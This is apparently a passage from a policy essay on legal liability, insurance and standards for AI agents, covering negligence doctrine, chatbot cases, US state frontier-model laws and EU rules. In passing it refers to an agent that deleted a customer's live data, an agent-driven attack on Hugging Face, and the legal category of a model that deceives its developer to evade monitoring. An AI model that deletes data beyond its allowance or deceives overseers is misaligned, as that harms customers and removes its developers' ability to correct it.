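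CSIS is more doubtful, pointing out that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and that a faulty model could affect thousands of customers at once. OpenAI reportedly has no more than $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which suggests that insurers are not yet willing to take on very large ones.

A market can also grow without making anyone safer, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this happened with cyber insurance. Sharkey and Abraham's prediction is compatible with that view, and Abraham has doubted that insurers prevent many accidents. Trout and colleagues respond that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarter of large cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020, which they attribute partly to better security requirements and advice. But some of those insurers may have chosen safer customers, which would have lowered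 their own losses without reducing total losses.

#### How liability rules affect the cost of cover

Insurance also depends on whether the law holds a company liable. When nobody can explain an AI system's decision, victims may find it hard to prove that the company was careless. Many legal scholars therefore favour strict liability, under which the company pays even if it took reasonable care. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect.

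Suppose an AI-controlled delivery vehicle injures a woman and her health insurance pays for her treatment. Under strict liability, the vehicle company must insure against the same injury, and it passes the cost on in its prices. In Geistfeld's account, the public then pays twice to insure against one injury. Strict liability might still make companies more careful, but people would be worse off if that extra safety were worth less than the extra insurance costs.

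This argument is strongest for physical injuries, because many people already have health insurance, and weaker for most of the harm that agents have caused so far. A car rental firm that loses its bookings when a supplier's agent deletes them may not be insured for that loss, so requiring the supplier to insure against it would duplicate little existing coverage.

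## How law refers to standards for AI agents

No American statute appears to require the deployer of an AI agent to follow a particular technical standard. A standard can still affect who pays when an agent causes harm, because lawmakers and courts can give it legal force in several ways:

- **A statute requires it by name.** Congress did this with the toy standard, ASTM F963, but has not done so for agents. California's law on advanced AI models mentions "industry-consensus best practices" without saying which ones.
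- **A court treats it as evidence of reasonable care.** No court appears to have done this in a case about an agent yet.
- **Compliance earns a defence or a presumption.** Under Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. But the act mainly bans deliberate misuse, so this defence has little to do with accidental deletions.

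### When common practice is not enough

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a radio weather forecast. The two tugs had missed the forecasts because the only radios on board were the masters' own sets, which did not work.

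In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs unseaworthy for lack of good radios, although only one towing line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand rejected the owner's defence that it had done what most of the trade did. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and gave crews warnings they could get in no other way. The barges' owner shared the liability because the barges were also unseaworthy, as their pumps had failed.

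If an agent deletes a customer's data, the customer could make the same argument about backups the agent can't reach. If such backups are cheap and effective, a deployer could not escape liability just by showing that few other deployers keep them.

The cargo owners also had good evidence that radios would have prevented the loss, because the Montrose's master testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the one broadcast that evening. It could be harder to prove that an approval step would have prevented a deletion. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a deployer without an approval step could argue that its reviewer would probably have approved the deletion anyway. A 48-hour delay on deletions is easier to defend as a precaution, since PocketOS discovered its loss within a day.

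In 1928, a statute already covered ships' radios, but it concerned transmitters for calling for help, and the court found it irrelevant to a claim about missed forecasts. An ISO 42001 certificate might have the same weakness in a case about an AI agent, because it may have little bearing on whether that agent should have had a key to a live database.

Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to NIST's AI framework, which offers no certification, more than to ISO 42001. Courts already prefer NIST's cybersecurity framework to ISO 27001, apparently because it is free to read and comes from a government body.

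### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed the test for negligence as algebra. In January 1944 the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody knew that it was leaking.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand wrote that the care an owner owes depends on three quantities. P is the probability of an accident, L is the loss it would cause, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if:

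$$B < P \times L$$

The court held that in such a busy harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. The owner therefore could not recover all of its loss from the sinking.

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its cloud storage, with a 1 in 200 chance each year that the agent permanently deletes data worth $600,000. The expected loss (P × L) is $3,000 a year. A separate backup that costs $1,500 a year would prevent nearly all of that loss, so the company would be negligent not to keep one.

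The company could also have a person approve each of the agent's 10,000 deletions a year. At 30 seconds each and $60 an hour, this would cost $5,000. With the backup in place, a wrong deletion might cause only a day's disruption, costing $20,000, so approval could save at most an expected $100, and skipping it would not be negligent. But if all the risk lies in the 100 deletions that touch live data, approving only those would cost $50. Skipping that check would be negligent if reviewers caught most of the mistakes.

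The result therefore depends on which precaution the injured party proposes, and a standard can help by describing a precaution whose burden is low enough. It also depends on P, the probability of harm, which is hard to estimate for agents without exposure figures. Judges and juries usually weigh these quantities roughly rather than calculate them.

Lawyers disagree about how well negligence suits agents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to others. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a deployer is not negligent if any further precaution would cost more than the harm it would be expected to prevent, so the victim bears the loss. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies of the opposite danger, that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as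 evidence of inadequate safeguards. If so, records of tests and controls would matter even to a deployer that had taken every worthwhile precaution.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This contradicted another page on the site, and the airline refused a refund.

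In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and had breached that duty. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

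No technical standard played a part in the decision. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. Good test records might have helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care, but it would still have had to explain why its website gave two different answers.

German courts reached similar results in 2026. A clinic's chatbot had falsely told people that its two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. If that continues, following a standard could help a company avoid false answers, but it would not be a defence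 once a chatbot had given one. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), another German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves.

All three cases concern false statements, but an important ruling on an agent's actions came in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there on the customer's instructions. Amazon sued under a federal law against unauthorised computer access, and in March a district court granted an injunction (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) gives the background).

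The appeals court vacated the injunction, reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' warning that they had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling therefore does not address what precautions a deployer owes to people its agent harms, and it leaves open whether Amazon could sue the customers.

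Other courts may put more responsibility on the vendor. PYMNTS describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool was a legal agent of the employers using it, meaning that it acted on their behalf. Under that theory, the vendor could be directly liable along with the employers.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers deployers. Defendants may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was partly at fault, and they could use compliance with a standard to support either argument.

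### The state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue is above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
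| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer chooses which ones, but it must then comply with its own framework. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding on a developer that commits to it in its framework.

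*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that a new state office will have the power to make rules. The attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, confirms that injured people cannot sue under it.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These safeguards are useful, but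 developers still choose and pay their auditors, and the same arrangement led to misleading audit reports at factories in Gujarat.

#### Why most deployers fall outside

These laws use "deploy" to mean a developer's release of a model to others. A hospital that uses an agent in its records department has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53 places no obligations on it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act also does not regulate deployers as a separate class. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, but the standard it describes is for developers.

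The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In California and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Other critical incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. The PocketOS deletion would not have qualified, even if Anthropic had been running the agent.

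It is less clear whether the laws cover the attack on Hugging Face. The attack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack software, not trying to make them deceive the company, so lawyers could argue either way.

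Schwarcz and Wolff welcomed SB 53's emphasis on reporting because it can build up the kind of data that cyber insurers lacked. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports. This will help with rare disasters at large developers, but insurers and standards committees won't learn from it how often agents delete customers' data or which precautions work.

### The European Union

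The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, mainly those that use "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that tidies a software company's storage probably would not.

#### Harmonised standards

The EU AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as effective human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission has asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) follows the harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.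 The provider may also prove compliance another way.

Under this arrangement, the legislature sets the goals and engineers write the tests, but the law is hard to apply until the engineers finish. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

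#### Serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities, which would bring in reports from the organisations that run the agents. The definition of a serious incident is much wider than the American states' definition and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

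#### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Standards matter indirectly here, because courts must take safety requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective. Courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Following a harmonised standard could help a manufacturer avoid a finding of defect, but it would not guarantee that the product was safe.

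The directive covers data loss only for individuals who did not use the data professionally. A woman whose agent deletes her family photographs could claim against the agent's manufacturer, but a European equivalent of PocketOS could not, nor could the car rental firms that relied on it. The directive mainly targets manufacturers, so a deployer would usually be liable under it only after substantially modifying the product.

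### Federal inquiries and tests

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any law specific to AI. A vendor that advertises a certificate but ignores its conditions could therefore face FTC action, even though the standard behind the certificate is voluntary. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat agents as independent actors, which suggests that the agency would hold companies responsible for what their agents do.

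The federal government has also begun testing models before their release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days early, though Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice. The tests take place before deployers connect the models to their own systems, so they could not have found PocketOS's stray token.

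### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a law that protects companies from some liability if they meet stated conditions. Ohio passed one for cybersecurity in 2018. A business sued for inadequate security after hackers steal personal data has a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The law lists several, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO 27000 family. The required programme depends partly on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data, and the business has a year to adapt when a framework changes. Utah and Iowa have similar laws, while Connecticut's protects only against punitive damages.

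A legislature could offer deployers of agents the same bargain. Small companies would know what to do and would have a reason to adopt a standard even if no insurer or customer demanded it. Ohio's law doesn't require a certificate, but a business must prove its compliance in court, so it needs good records.

Some legislation for AI developers already refers to rules made by other governments. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would treat a developer as complying with part of the proposed act if it agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

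Lawmakers risk protecting companies that follow a weak standard. If a state had made AIUC-1 certification a complete defence in July 2026, a vendor could have qualified without including an approval step, a delay before deletion or backups beyond the agent's reach. A customer who lost all their data might then have received no compensation. Trout and colleagues point out that a more general standard, such as one that refers only to "best practices", goes out of date more slowly but gives companies and auditors little guidance.

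A safe harbour also takes away the power Hand used in *The T.J. Hooper* when he found that almost a whole trade had been too slow to adopt radios. If a statute had protected every owner whose tugs met the trade's own code, and that code had not required radios, the cargo owners would have lost on that point.

A presumption that evidence can overturn would be safer than a complete defence. Some proposals would give this presumption only to products that pass an audit by a government-licensed verifier. A legislature could also let the presumption lapse if nobody revised the standard within, say, a year, and limit it to hazards the standard tests. A deployer whose agent was certified to resist hidden instructions would then still have to explain why the agent could delete the only copy of a customer's records.
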